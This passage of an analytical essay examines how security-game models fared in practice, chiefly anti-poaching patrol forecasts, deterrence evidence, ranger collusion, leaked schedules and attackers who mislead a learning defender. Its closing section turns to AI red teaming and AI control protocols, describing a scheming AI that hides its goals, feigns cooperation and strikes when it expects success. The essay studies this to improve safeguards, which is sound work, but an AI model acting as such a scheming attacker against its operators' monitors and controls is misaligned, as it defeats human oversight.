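| Srepok, December 2018–January 2019 | 14 of 42 | 5 of 40 | 0 of 36 |
| Srepok, February–March 2019 | 7 of 22 | 2 of 25 | none |

The order is right in every trial, but the Murchison Falls figures are less convincing than they look. Rangers there patrolled the high-risk cells much more thoroughly, although nobody had told them which cells were high-risk. In the first trial they walked about 4 kilometers in each high-risk cell and 1.3 kilometers in each low-risk cell. Per 100 kilometers, they found poaching in 8 high-risk cells and in 16 medium-risk or low-risk cells, which reverses the order.

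Xu and colleagues prefer to count by cell because the model predicts whether poachers attack a cell, not how many findings rangers make per distance walked. Counting by distance also understates poaching in high-risk cells, since a second finding in the same cell isn't counted. The true difference probably lies between the two measures' results. In the second trial, rangers found poaching more often in high-risk than in low-risk cells by either measure.

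Xu and colleagues suggest that the extra effort reflects what rangers already sensed about where poachers go, and that the model's predictions matched it. If so, the forecasts were sound, but experienced rangers learned less from them than the table implies.

Srepok provides the best evidence. Its 72 rangers covered 4,300 square kilometers, mostly by motorbike, and past patrols had recorded poaching in fewer than 1 in 200 of the training data points. In the first trial, the rangers found poaching in 14 high-risk cells and no low-risk ones. They traveled 104 kilometers in high-risk areas and 84 in low-risk ones, so a difference in effort cannot explain the result. The statistical tests overstate the certainty because they treat every cell as independent. The cells came from only five blocks in each risk group, and a single gang could have set snares throughout a block. But the second trial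 produced the same pattern.

During the first month of the test in Srepok, rangers removed more than 1,000 snares, compared with 200 or 300 in a usual month. Removing them probably saved many animals, but the increase is a poor measure of the forecasts, because better forecasts may explain only part of it. Rangers found poaching in 32 cells that month, but in only 19 cells in the test areas over two months, so some of the finds must have come from elsewhere in the sanctuary. The number of rangers had also more than doubled since 2016.

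### One map, two kinds of poacher

Together these tests make a good case that the models can predict where rangers will find snares, even in places they have seldom visited. That is more than any earlier deployment had shown about its attackers, but it does not validate a theory of how poachers choose or react. A model can learn that snares turn up near water without capturing whether poachers go there for the animals, for the easy path or because their fathers did.

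The difference matters once rangers act on the forecast. Suppose poachers set 70 of every 100 snares in area A and 30 in area B. Rangers spend half their days in each area and find every snare in the one they are guarding, so they find 50 on average. The forecast correctly marks A as riskier, and the rangers move there full time. If poachers choose A from habit, rangers now find 70. If poachers notice and set 70 of their snares in B instead, rangers find 30, fewer than before they had the forecast.

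Both kinds of poacher produce the same records and the same map before the patrols move. The field tests compared different areas under one pattern of patrols, so a correct map would have passed with either kind of poacher. To plan routes, Xu and colleagues assumed that each cell has its own poacher, who either sets snares there or does not, and who cannot respond to a patrol by moving to the next cell.

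## How poachers respond to patrols, and help from inside

A security game needs an attacker who reacts to protection. To find out whether poachers react, researchers have to look at what happens to poaching in a place after its patrols change.

### Fewer finds without fewer snares

Managers commonly plot offenses found per kilometer of patrol against kilometers patrolled. Dobson, Milner-Gulland and Beale (2019), in *Detecting deterrence from patrol data*, call this the most common measure of deterrence and warn that patrols' own records inevitably contain biases. Suppose four snares lie in a valley. Rangers who walk 10 kilometers find two, and rangers who walk 40 kilometers find all four. Finds drop from 0.2 to 0.1 per kilometer, which looks like deterrence although no poacher has changed his plans.

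Removing snares creates a similar problem. Rangers can't find a snare in July if they removed it in June, so finding fewer snares in July may only mean that they have cleared out old ones. Rangers often can't tell whether a poacher set a snare yesterday or months ago, according to Mongabay, a conservation news site. Patrolling where trouble is likely can also skew rangers' records, as it may have skewed the campus police's.

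Raw counts of poaching signs can be misleading when patrols change. In *Are ranger patrols effective in reducing poaching-related threats within protected areas?*, Moore, Mulindahabi and colleagues (2018) estimated that the share of sites with poaching in Rwanda's Nyungwe National Park fell from 69 percent in 2006 to 58 percent in 2016. Yet rangers recorded 2,759 snares, camps and other signs of poaching in 2006 and 9,473 in 2015. The estimate accounts for growth in the number of patrols and in the chance that a patrol noticed poaching where it was present, which rose from about 6 to 13 percent.

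### Two parks in Uganda

Xu, Perrault and colleagues (2020), in *Game Theory on the Ground*, looked for deterrence in ranger records from Queen Elizabeth and Murchison Falls for 2010 to 2016. They divided the parks into one-square-kilometer cells and modeled the chance that rangers find poaching in cell i:

log odds of a find = aᵢ + β × current patrols + γ × past patrols

Here aᵢ is the cell's lasting attraction for poachers, β measures how much more rangers find when they patrol more, and γ measures deterrence. Because the formula includes current patrols, a drop in finds caused by less patrolling does not count as deterrence.

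The researchers ran the analysis eight times, with periods from a month to a year, and γ was negative every time. In Queen Elizabeth, about 1.4 extra kilometers of patrol in a cell over three months lowered the odds of a find in the next three months by about 7 percent. In the year-to-year analysis, one standard deviation of extra patrolling lowered the odds by 26 percent in both parks.

The estimates for the two parks are suspiciously similar. The year-to-year value of γ is −0.306 in both, and two other pairs of values differ by no more than 0.003, even though the paired values come from periods of different lengths. Parks 500 kilometers apart, with different terrain and patrols, are very unlikely to produce such similar numbers by chance, so there may be an error in the analysis. The paper also gives no standard errors. These problems make the size of the effect less believable than its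 direction.

Xu and colleagues then replaced past patrols with past finds in their model, reasoning that poachers seldom see rangers but do notice when a snare is gone. Of 89,491 patrol observations in Queen Elizabeth, only 111 were sightings of poachers, and 54 of those led to an arrest or a fine. If poachers learn about patrols mainly from missing snares, they know much less than a security game assumes.

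Past finds had a stronger effect than past patrols in six of the eight analyses, but luck could produce much of the effect of past finds. Suppose rangers find snares in a cell in two of seven years, purely at random. After a year with a find, only one of the other six years has another, so the chance of a find next year is one in six, compared with two in six after a year without a find. This difference can look like deterrence in a model that estimates the cell's attraction from the same seven years. The problem is worst when there are few periods, as in the year-to-year analysis, which showed the strongest effect.

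To see where poachers went, the researchers added past finds in the surrounding cells to their model. An increase of one standard deviation in past finds across the eight nearest cells raised the odds of a find in the middle cell by about 49 percent. They interpret this as displacement, with poachers moving away from places where they had lost snares. It could also mean that poachers set snares in clusters, so that cells near a find are more likely to contain snares too.

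*Robust Reinforcement Learning Under Minimax Regret for Green Security* (2021), a later paper by some of the same researchers, reports that more patrols in neighboring cells also raised the likelihood of poaching. This is better evidence of displacement because patrols are the rangers' actions, not another trace of the same poachers, but it isn't conclusive. Rangers who expect poaching in an area may patrol all around it.

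Displacement can be acceptable to a park. Xu told Mongabay that keeping poachers out of areas with many animals might be worth some losses nearby. But a manager who counts only the snares in the protected area will overestimate what the patrols achieved.

### What ten percent means

Dobson and colleagues note that conservationists often assume patrols work mainly by deterrence, because arrests are rare and rangers miss most snares. Xu and colleagues make the same argument, citing an estimate that rangers remove only 10 percent of snares. If that is right, patrols can justify their cost only by keeping poachers from setting snares. But the low removal rate also makes deterrence harder to explain, because a poacher who sets 20 snares would lose only two pieces of wire, which gives him little reason to stay away.

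The 10 percent figure comes from Moore and colleagues, who estimated the chance that one patrol finds any sign of poaching at a site where poachers are active that year. Over 31 visits, the chance of at least one find is 1 − 0.9³¹, or about 96 percent. At the average of 10.9 visits a year, it is about 68 percent. None of these numbers is the share of snares that rangers remove, because a patrol that finds one snare may miss five others. That share could be well above or below 10 percent, so the figure cannot show how much patrols must rely on deterrence to reduce poaching.

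The Rwandan study contains more direct evidence. At sites with poaching, the chance that it would be gone the next year was 7 percent without patrols, 20 percent with 20 patrols a year and 57 percent with 50. Moore and colleagues conclude that patrols deter poaching, but patrols could produce the same result by removing snares. Deterrence should also keep poaching from starting at new sites, but the number of patrols had no discernible effect on this. New poaching was less common near ranger posts, which fits deterrence, though most posts were near the park boundary and something else about those areas may have kept poachers away.

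### A field test with a second use

The best evidence comes from Murchison Falls, where rangers had tested PAWS's forecasts in seldom-patrolled areas. The test had changed patrols for a reason other than a recent rise in poaching, so Guo, Xu and Perrault (2022), in *Patrols Deter Poachers*, could compare places where patrols had increased with similar places where they had not.

The researchers matched cells by past patrols, predicted risk, and distance to the park boundary and to patrol posts. They used a neural network to estimate how likely rangers were to find poaching at each level of patrol effort, and from that, the chance that a cell with no finds had poaching anyway. They then compared poaching after the test with how far patrols during the test had departed from the expected level.

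Each additional unit of patrol lowered the log odds of poaching by 0.313 (95 percent confidence interval 0.047 to 0.578), which multiplied the odds by about 0.73. The change in probability depends on how common poaching was to begin with, and the starting values in the table are only examples.

| Chance of poaching before | After one more unit of patrol | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.7% | 2.9–4.8% |
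| 20% | 15.5% | 12.3–19.3% |
| 50% | 42.2% | 35.9–48.8% |

If the chance of poaching starts at 20 percent, the extra patrol prevents it in about one cell in 22, or in fewer than one in 100 at the weak end of the interval.

In her thesis, *On the Effect of Ranger Patrols on Deterring Poaching*, Guo (2022) describes the test sites as randomly selected. But the patrols were not random, because rangers favored the high-risk blocks and, as Xu and colleagues report, never reached some of the others. If rangers sensed where poachers would be, the study may understate deterrence, because the extra patrols went to places where poaching was about to be more common.

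Displacement would distort the estimate the other way. Suppose two matched cells would each have had 20 snares, but extra patrols in one lead poachers to set five of those snares in the other. The patrolled cell now has 15 snares and the comparison cell has 25, a difference of ten, although only five moved and the total is still 40. This matters only if poachers move into cells the researchers used for comparison, but the Ugandan evidence suggests that they do not move far.

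An abstract on a University of Oxford events page, apparently for a later version of the study, reports a larger effect. One extra kilometer of patrol in a square kilometer cut the chance of poaching in the next month by 45 percent, which would turn a 20 percent chance into 11 percent. If the earlier estimate was also per kilometer of patrol, the new one lies outside its confidence interval, so the size of the effect seems to depend heavily on the analysis. The abstract also reports that deterrence is strongest in accessible areas and that better allocation of patrols could increase it by up to 46.6 percent. A paper with a similar title was under review in September 2025, according to Xu's CV (2025).

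Evidence from other parks is more limited. In *The evidence base for ranger patrol effectiveness in conservation*, Rytwinski, Pickles and colleagues (2026) examined 57 studies and found only 15 that measured wildlife numbers and had something to compare them with. Places and periods with patrols tended to have more animals, but the researchers could not confirm that patrols were the cause, partly because parks had often introduced other measures at the same time.

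### Rhinos killed near ranger camps

Poachers who kill rhinos for their horns have far more to gain than those who set snares for meat. *Dehorning reduces rhino poaching* (2025), a paper in *Science* led by the conservation researcher Timothy Kuiper, examined reserves around Kruger National Park in South Africa. Rangers, tracking dogs and cameras had contributed to more than 700 arrests, but the study found no statistical evidence that these measures reduced poaching. Reserves with the most poaching pressure may also spend the most on rangers, which would hide some of the rangers' effect. Dehorning rhinos cut poaching by about 78 percent for 1.2 percent of the protection budget.

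The paper lists corruption among the likely reasons why enforcement achieved so little. Kuiper, Olivier and colleagues (2025), in *Colluding rhino poachers exploit space–time variation in opportunity and risk*, looked for signs of it in Sabi Sand, a private reserve in the same region. Their records covered 560 incidents from 2011 to 2021, of which 399 were fence crossings, some possibly by people hunting for meat. The analysis of where poachers killed rhinos used 104 carcasses, and a second used 154 incidents that also included sightings of poachers, armed clashes and gunshots.

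The researchers compared these locations with random points in the reserve. Poachers killed more rhinos near waterholes and fewer near tourist lodges and main roads, as expected if they were looking for rhinos and avoiding witnesses. But they also killed more rhinos near the five ranger camps, whereas in Nyungwe poaching was less likely near ranger posts.

To test whether the dangerous areas moved, the researchers used a method epidemiologists use to detect disease outbreaks. It searches for places and periods with more cases than one would expect if location and time were unrelated. From August 2019 to October 2021, poachers killed ten rhinos in an area of 58 square kilometers and seven in the other 520. Another large area had no killings for 881 days, although poachers killed 45 rhinos there at other times.

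Kuiper and colleagues suggest that poachers worked with rangers at particular camps and moved on when the reserve identified their helpers. Sabi Sand gives its staff polygraph tests, and follow-up investigations there and in neighboring reserves found many cases of rangers helping poachers, mainly by telling them where rhinos and patrols were. Staff who had been on duty near a killing failed the tests more often than staff in general. This fits collusion, but innocent people may also fail more often when questioned about a nearby crime.

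The map is weaker evidence than the investigations. Kuiper and colleagues consider that rangers might find more carcasses near their camps, but estimate that staff find at least 95 percent of carcasses within a month, which is plausible for an animal as large as a rhino in a heavily patrolled reserve. They also consider that the reserve might have built the camps where poaching was already common, and reply that the camps stayed in place while the dangerous areas moved. This reply is less convincing, because the camps could stand in generally dangerous parts of the reserve while poaching shifted from one of those parts to another.

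Rhinos may also be more common near some camps. The reserve counted them from the air once a year, late in the dry season, so the model may not have adjusted for this properly. With only five camps, an unusual feature of one or two could explain much of the pattern. Without the investigations, the map would justify asking questions about the camps but not suspecting the rangers.

### When the schedule leaks

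A ranger who tells poachers where tonight's patrol is going gives them something that no attacker in the earlier models had: the day's schedule.

In the two-target game, the defender's one unit is at A on 60 percent of days, and she expects to lose 1.8. Suppose the attacker learns each morning where the unit is. When it is at A, he attacks B and she loses 3. When it is at B, he attacks A and she loses 10. Her average loss is

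0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 10 = 5.8.

His average gain rises from 2 to 5.6, and no guard ever catches him. If he can also delay the attack without penalty, he waits for a day when the unit is at B. Then he always attacks A, and she loses 10.

| What the attacker knows | Unit at A 60% of days | Unit at A 77% of days (maximin) | Unit always at A |
|---|---|---|---|
| The probabilities | 1.80 | 2.31 | 3.00 |
| Today's schedule | 5.80 | 4.62 | 3.00 |
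| Today's schedule, and he can wait | 10.00 | 10.00 | 3.00 |

The maximin plan's guarantee of 2.31 depended on keeping the day's schedule secret. If the schedule leaks every day, the best plan is to stop randomizing and leave the unit at A. The attacker then goes to B, which hurts the defender much less than losing A would.

If schedules leak only occasionally, the defender does better to keep randomizing. When the attacker must strike on a given day and has a chance p of learning the schedule, she loses 1.8 + 4p on average under the equilibrium plan. With one leak in ten days, that is 2.2, compared with 3 if she keeps the unit at A. Randomizing loses less until schedules leak on about 30 percent of days. To choose between the two plans, she therefore has to estimate how often her own side leaks, which the attacker's past choices of target may not reveal.

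A guard who deliberately ignores an attack does more damage than one who leaks the schedule. If the attacker has bribed the unit stationed at A, the unit does not protect A, and the defender can lose 10 every time. Drawing the schedule at the last minute would reduce leaks but would not help against a bribed unit. Dehorning has an advantage over patrols in both cases, because help from a ranger does not make a dehorned rhino more valuable.

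PAWS's forecasts will also underestimate the poaching risk in an area if rangers who collude with poachers there omit snares or carcasses from their patrol records.

### PAWS since the field tests

In 2020 Mongabay reported that PAWS would soon reach parks around the world through SMART, software that rangers in more than 800 protected areas were using to record their patrols. The next release was to include maps of poaching risk, and a route-planning tool would follow. The designers had learned in Cambodia that rangers leave a planned path to follow clues such as trampled grass, so they no longer thought it realistic to prescribe an exact route.

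SMART later described PAWS as a beta version available for testing with SMART 7. It also published an account of a visit to the Rio Bravo reserve in Belize, where Xu's CV lists a workshop in August 2022. The account covers predictions of where offenses are likely but does not mention randomized patrols. Rangers already knew some of the high-risk areas on the map. The reserve had no snares, and its main problems were illegal logging and hunting with guns, which the earlier field tests had not been designed to predict.

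SMART is due to be replaced by EarthRanger, a rival system that shows patrols and animals in real time. SMART's owners and EarthRanger announced an alliance called SERCA in October 2025, according to WCS's *The SMART Partnership and EarthRanger Announce New Global Alliance to Transform Conservation* (2025). Mongabay's *Flagship conservation platforms SMART and EarthRanger join forces in new tech partnership* (2026) reports that EarthRanger will take over SMART's functions and adopt the SERCA name, with a gradual rollout expected to begin before the end of 2026. SMART was by then in use at 1,200 sites. The Mongabay article does not mention PAWS, so it is unclear whether the new product will include the forecasts.

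Uganda's wildlife authority began using EarthRanger in 2021, first at Murchison Falls and later at Queen Elizabeth, according to Oxpeckers' *The tech inside Uganda’s militarised conservation state*. Live patrol locations could help managers notice when a patrol does not go where it should, but they could also help poachers avoid patrols if someone in the control room leaked them.

The PAWS researchers' newest forecasting model, which Kong and colleagues published in August 2025, partly accounts for how poachers react to patrols. It uses the previous month's patrols as an input and passes information between neighboring cells, so it can learn patterns that look like deterrence and displacement. On past records from Murchison Falls, it averaged 0.411 on the same precision-recall measure used for Queen Elizabeth, against 0.367 for logistic regression. Kong and colleagues train on no more than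 the latest three years of records because changes in staffing, prices and land use make older ones a poor guide. No field trial has yet tested the model against poachers who can respond to the patrols it recommends.

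## Which assumptions failed, and what replaced them

The table compares the seven cases. "The odds" are the coverage probabilities, as opposed to the schedule for a particular day.

| Case | Rationality | Surveillance | Payoffs | What exposed the errors | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles airport (ARMOR) | No mistakes: refuted for volunteers, untested for terrorists | Attacker knows the odds: untested | Police estimates for roads and terminals: probably incomplete | Laboratory games; the 2013 shooting | None reported at the airport |
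| Air marshals and screening (IRIS, GUARDS, threat screening game) | No mistakes: untested | Attacker knows the odds: probably false for one bomber, otherwise untested | Features of each flight: contradicted by one bomber's account. Screening payoffs: untested | FBI interviews after a failed attack | None reported for IRIS |
| Port of Boston (PROTECT) | Mistakes follow QR: mixed results in the laboratory, untested in the port | Attacker knows the odds: untested | Exactly opposed interests: untested | Laboratory games, before deployment | QR in place of a flawless attacker |
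| Los Angeles Metro (TRUSTS) | Riders weigh the fine against the fare: untested | Riders know the odds: untested | Average fine of $100: probably too high | Test runs and a 21-day trial | Patrol policies that adjust to delays |
| First anti-poaching patrols (PAWS) | SUQR: supported in the laboratory, untested in the forest | Poachers know the odds: untested | Known and fixed: refuted | Seven days of test patrols | Terrain map; payoff ranges and minimax regret |
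| Snare prediction (CAPTURE, INTERCEPT) | SUQR: little better than chance on ranger records | Poachers know current patrols: doubtful, not tested separately | Features of each cell: useful for forecasts | Ranger records | Allowance for missed snares; decision trees |
| Poachers' response to patrols | Poachers react to protection: supported, size uncertain | The day's schedule is secret: refuted where rangers leaked it | A rhino's value to poachers: not in doubt | Changes in patrols; staff investigations | Forecasts that use past patrols; dehorning |

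Researchers worked mostly on assumptions about attackers' rationality, where a laboratory game could reveal an error for a few hundred dollars. The two airport attackers exposed errors in the assumed payoffs. Both may have chosen well given their goals, but the planners had apparently not listed those goals. Assumptions about surveillance remain mostly untested because an agency can rarely find out what an attacker knew. Short field trials mainly revealed the defender's own errors, such as interrupted patrols and a route across a lake, which were also the easiest to fix.

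None of the repairs reliably handles an attacker whose aim the modelers didn't list. *Automated Security Response through Online Learning with Adaptive Conjectures* (Hammar, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of NotPetya, malware that spread in 2017. Its purpose was destruction, but researchers first took it for ransomware, and many organizations responded as they would to extortion, which delayed effective responses. Hammar and colleagues designed a defender who updates her model of the attacker as evidence comes in, and they prove that she settles on the best-fitting model among those she considers. If she considers only models of extortionists, she will settle on one of them even when the attacker's aim is destruction.

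### When a wrong surveillance assumption matters

An attacker may know less or more than the odds that each target is guarded. Knowing less often doesn't change the defender's best plan. Korzhyk and colleagues' condition is that a unit able to cover a group of targets can also cover any part of that group. When this holds and there is a single attack, the strong Stackelberg plan is also a Nash equilibrium plan, because both kinds of plan make the attacker's best option as poor as possible. Port patrols and the Los Angeles checkpoints both meet the condition.

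Korzhyk and colleagues also considered a defender who knows that the attacker may have seen her plan, but not how likely that is. When the condition holds, the same plan is an equilibrium plan whatever the probability, so she doesn't have to estimate it.

The condition fails in a game with four targets and one unit that must cover either targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4.

| Target | Attacker, unguarded | Attacker, guarded | Defender, unguarded | Defender, guarded |
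|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | −3 | −2 |
| 3 or 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The defender wants the attacker to choose target 1. If he is watching, she guards targets 1 and 2 on half of all days. Both are then worth 3.5 to him, he breaks the tie in her favor by attacking target 1, and she gets 9.5. If he is not watching, leaving target 1 open doesn't attract him. Targets 3 and 4 never appeal to him, so she should guard targets 1 and 2 every day. He works this out and attacks target 2, and she gets −2.

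If she uses the half-and-half plan against this second attacker, she gets −2.5. That is only half a point less than the right plan would give her, but 12 points less than the 9.5 she expected. An agency that used such a forecast to decide how many units to buy would make a much bigger mistake in that decision than in its schedule.

Games in which the strong Stackelberg plan is not also a Nash plan seem to be uncommon when the attacker strikes once. Korzhyk and colleagues generated 1,000 random games for each of many settings. With one attack and units that had to cover two or three targets together, fewer than 6 percent of games were of this kind, and the share fell to zero as the number of possible assignments grew. This is encouraging for the air marshals, who mostly cover pairs of flights and have many pairs to choose from.

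When the attacker could strike two or three targets at once, the two kinds of plan differed much more often. A defender may guard a target mainly to steer a watching attacker elsewhere, and that guard is largely wasted if the attacker isn't watching.

An attacker who knows the actual schedule, not just the odds, is a more serious problem. In the two-target game from the first section, a daily leak of the schedule raises the defender's loss from 1.8 to 5.8. An agency in that position has more to gain from finding the leaker than from improving its model of how attackers choose.

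### What quantal response buys

Rahman and colleagues treat QR as a safeguard against a wrong model of the attacker. They built four simulated games from two computer networks, scoring each network's software flaws with an older and a newer method. For each game, they computed a plan for each of six assumed values of λ, from 0.5 to 50, and tested it against attackers with each of those values. The QR plan beat the strong Stackelberg plan in all 144 combinations, including those where the assumed λ was a hundred times too high or too low.

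The margins were often tiny. In the one game with every result printed, the gain was between 0.03 and 0.49 points on a loss of about 77, or at most 0.6 percent. The gain was much larger in the same network under the older scoring, where the strong Stackelberg plan got about −80 and the QR plan for λ = 2 got −65.5 against the attacker it was designed for.

Rahman and colleagues also report that QR improved the defender's result by 46 to 175 percent in a separate test, where they changed the game's parameters in 25 ways, such as raising the reward for catching an attacker. These percentages are hard to interpret. One of the 25 versions has the same capture reward and escape penalty as the main game, but its reported gain is at least 77 percent, compared with less than 1 percent in the main test. The payoffs were rescaled for each version, and a percentage change in utility depends on where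 zero falls on the scale. Adding 100 to every payoff would change the percentage without changing anyone's choices. Rahman and colleagues themselves call the absolute margins modest and emphasize how consistently QR came out ahead.

The gain comes from how the QR planner handles ties. She expects the attacker to spread his attacks over the tied machines, so she adjusts the plan until it matters less which of them he picks. The gain does not come from guarding different machines. In the game with the small margins, the two plans placed decoys on the same five machines in nearly the same proportions, and the same machines mattered most under both models.

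If ties explain most of the benefit, a defender may not need a good estimate of λ. Rahman and colleagues computed a plan for the worst of the six values of λ, and it averaged −77.22 across all six. The QR plan for λ = 2 did almost as well, averaging −77.25, while the strong Stackelberg plan averaged −77.44. This supports the designers of PROTECT, who had to choose a λ without data on real attackers.

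But the argument about ties does not apply to PROTECT, because the Boston game was zero-sum and had no ties that could break in the defender's favor. Guarding against unfavorable ties matters most in games like ARMOR's, where the two sides value targets differently, although a test by ARMOR's designers suggested that ties made little difference to its dog patrols.

### The price of planning for the worst

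Maximin protects the defender against any choice of target, but it ignores whatever she knows about the attacker. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) gives a simple example. A defender has one guard for two targets and loses 1 if either is successfully attacked. The attacker gains 3 from a successful attack on A, 1 from a successful attack on B, and 0 from a failed attack. If the defender knows these payoffs, she guards A three quarters of the time and loses 0.25 on average. Maximin splits the guard's time equally, so the attacker chooses A and she loses 0.5 on average.

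Korzhyk and colleagues describe a game in which the attacker prefers target 1 whatever the defender does. A defender who uses maximin puts her only unit on target 2, because she would suffer the worst loss there. The attacker then attacks target 1, and she gets −1 instead of the 0 she would have got by guarding it. Maximin hurts her less in the two-target game, where it makes her lose 2.31 instead of 1.8.

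These comparisons assume that the alternative to maximin is a correct model. When the model is wrong, maximin can perform better. It beat the strong Stackelberg plan in one of the pirate games, and in the repeated poaching game on one map, SUQR overtook it only after five rounds of data.

How much a defender gives up by planning for the worst case also depends on how many kinds of attacker the plan covers. Under Rahman and colleagues' worst-case plan, the defender gave up almost nothing because the plan covered only six attackers, all of whom followed QR. Maximin covers even an attacker who would choose a worthless target out of spite. MATCH and minimax regret fall in between, since both use some information about what the attacker wants. They make most sense for an agency that thinks its payoff estimates are roughly right but not exact. An agency that expects a single attack and has little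 idea who might carry it out has more reason to use maximin, since it will have no later rounds to recover from a bad guess.

### Attackers who know they are being modeled

An agency that sees many attacks can try to learn the attacker's behavior instead of assuming it. Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2021), in *Learning Attacker's Bounded Rationality Model in Security Games*, trained a neural network to predict the defender's payoff from her plan, without any information about what the attacker valued or how he chose. They used 5,000 examples for each game, each from a simulated attacker who followed one of three standard models. Airport police will never collect that many records. Park rangers might, though not under thousands of different patrol plans.

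Learning from real attackers can also fail because an attacker who knows he is being modeled can mislead the defender. Suppose the defender in the two-target game doesn't know the attacker's payoffs. She tries different values of c, the share of days her unit spends at A, and watches where he attacks. If he responds honestly, she learns to use c = 0.6, and he then gains 2 while she loses 1.8.

Suppose he acts as though an unguarded A were worth 10 to him, an unguarded B were worth 3, and capture cost him nothing. These values are the negatives of hers, so she concludes that the game is zero-sum and raises c to about 0.77, which leaves B open more often. He then attacks B, gaining 2.85 while she loses 2.31.

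Gan and colleagues proved that this is generally the attacker's best trick. In a standard security game where he can imitate any payoffs, he can do no better than lead the defender to her maximin plan. She could have computed that plan without any information about him, so she gains nothing from learning. She also can't detect the trick from his choices, because he behaves exactly as an honest attacker with those payoffs would.

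*Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) extended the analysis to Stackelberg games in general. An attacker who knows the defender's payoffs can efficiently compute which false payoffs to imitate, and in some games this multiplies his gain many times over. But as long as he keeps up the pretense, the defender never gets less than her maximin plan would guarantee.

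The theory of Gan and colleagues leaves out what the attacker gives up while the defender is learning. If she tries c = 0.7, he has to attack A to keep up the deception. He gains 1 there on average instead of the 2.5 he would gain at B, a loss of 1.5. He later gains only 0.85 more per attack than he would have by being honest, so he needs two later attacks to make up for each lie. A terrorist who expects to strike once would gain nothing from lying. A poacher working alone would gain little, because he would bear the whole loss from setting snares in bad places while every other poacher in the park shared the benefit. A gang that controlled most of the poaching in a reserve might find lying worthwhile. None of the seven cases produced evidence of such deception, though nobody seems to have looked for it.

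Güçlü, Bose and Başar (2026), in *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design*, examined how the harm from deception depends on how much the other side can deceive. In their game, which has no targets or guards, a leader sets incentives for a follower whose preferences she is trying to learn, and he can distort his behavior to a limited extent. If he can't distort it at all, her total loss from not knowing his preferences grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so her average loss per round shrinks toward zero. If he can distort it by a fixed amount in every round, no learning method makes that average loss shrink to zero for every follower she might face. In one example, a little manipulation helped her because it happened to offset a bias in her learning method.

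A defender can discourage imitation by not always using the plan that looks best. In the two-target game, she could announce that whenever the attacker's payoffs appear to be the opposite of hers, she will stop slightly short of maximin, at c = 0.76. An attacker imitating that type would then have to choose A, which is worth only 0.4 to him, so he would do better to be honest. Gan and colleagues suggest adjustments of this kind and give an efficient method for finding the best policy when the defender can list the possible attackers. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019) gives an example with two types of poacher. The defender keeps the same patrols but changes which of two equally attractive areas one type is led to choose, which removes the other type's reason to imitate him.

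In Gan and colleagues' simulations, a defender who ignored deception usually lost very little. She lost much more when the researchers included a possible attacker whose payoffs were exactly opposed to hers, because the other attackers could imitate him. With the best policy, she sometimes did nearly as well in these cases as she would have against honest attackers. Security agencies may often be in this worse position, since it is hard to rule out an enemy who wants whatever hurts them most.

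Albert, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?*, are more optimistic about learning. They find that the leader can usually benefit from what she learns, even when the follower can plan ahead and mislead her as much as he likes. In games with random payoffs, the probability of this approaches 1 as the number of possible follower types grows. To benefit, she has to know how likely each type is and commit in advance to how she will use what she learns. If she cares only about the worst case, learning generally doesn't help her.

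These results are compatible with Gan and colleagues' theorem, which concerns a defender who always makes the obvious use of what she has learned. It is harder to apply these optimistic results to security because they come from games with random payoffs. In security, the two sides' interests are usually opposed, and the probabilities of attacker types are hard to estimate.

### What mistakes give away

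An attacker who makes honest mistakes is easier to learn about than one who makes none. Suppose the defender in the two-target game uses c = 0.6 and believes that the attacker values an unguarded A at 8, when he values it at 9. If he never errs, he will always attack A, just as he would if he valued it at 8.01 or 20, so she can tell from his attacks that she was wrong but not by how much.

If he follows QR with λ = 1, about 60 percent of his attacks go to A and 40 percent to B. Under QR,

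ln(q_A / q_B) = λ(Uᵃ_A − Uᵃ_B),

so this split tells her that A is worth about 0.4 more to him than B, and from that she can work out the value of 9. She needs plenty of data, though. After 100 attacks, ordinary chance would still leave her with a range of roughly 8 to 10.

*Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2022) generalized this idea. If the leader can observe how often the follower chooses each action, she can learn everything about his payoffs that affects his choices by trying only as many strategies as she has actions, however many actions he has. If she sees only individual choices, she needs more observations, but still far fewer than in the worst cases for a perfectly rational follower, where the number can grow exponentially with the size of the game.

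Wu and colleagues assume that the leader knows λ. If she thinks it is 2 when it is really 1, the payoff differences she infers will be half their true size. This error is harmless if she plans against the same QR attacker, because QR's predictions depend only on λ multiplied by the payoffs. It matters if she uses the inferred payoffs in another method or expects λ to stay the same in a different game. In the MATCH experiments, estimates of λ varied greatly from one payoff table to another.

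The result also depends on the attacker's mistakes being real. An attacker who deliberately sends an extra ten attacks in every hundred to A produces the same record as one who values A more highly, so the formula treats them alike. To tell them apart, the defender needs evidence other than the attacker's choice of targets, such as interviews with captured attackers or the prices buyers pay for what poachers take.

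## What the cases imply for AI red teaming and AI control protocols

Companies that build AI systems also have to prepare for attackers they know little about. AI red teaming means attacking an AI system, or the safeguards around it, to find weaknesses before they cause harm. An AI control protocol is a set of safeguards meant to keep outcomes acceptable even if the AI system works against its operators. Examples of these safeguards are limits on what the system can reach and monitors that can stop it.

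In red teaming, the attacker is often a person who wants the AI system's help with something harmful, while in a control protocol it is the system itself. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the most capable models, works on both. It says its red team has long attacked misuse safeguards, which are meant to stop people from getting harmful help. A newer group attacks control safeguards, which "address harmful actions that agents take of their own accord". An agent is an AI model that carries out long tasks by itself, using tools such as a web browser.

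A person misusing a model resembles the attackers in the earlier cases. He can send repeated requests and see which ones the model refuses, so he probably fits the surveillance assumption better than a terrorist trying to count air marshals does. An AI system is a less familiar attacker, but several incidents in 2026 left unusually detailed records of how one behaves.

### Reckless models and scheming models

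Work on AI control often starts from a scheming system, one that has hidden goals, pretends to cooperate and strikes when it expects to succeed. Such a system resembles the attacker in a Stackelberg security game.

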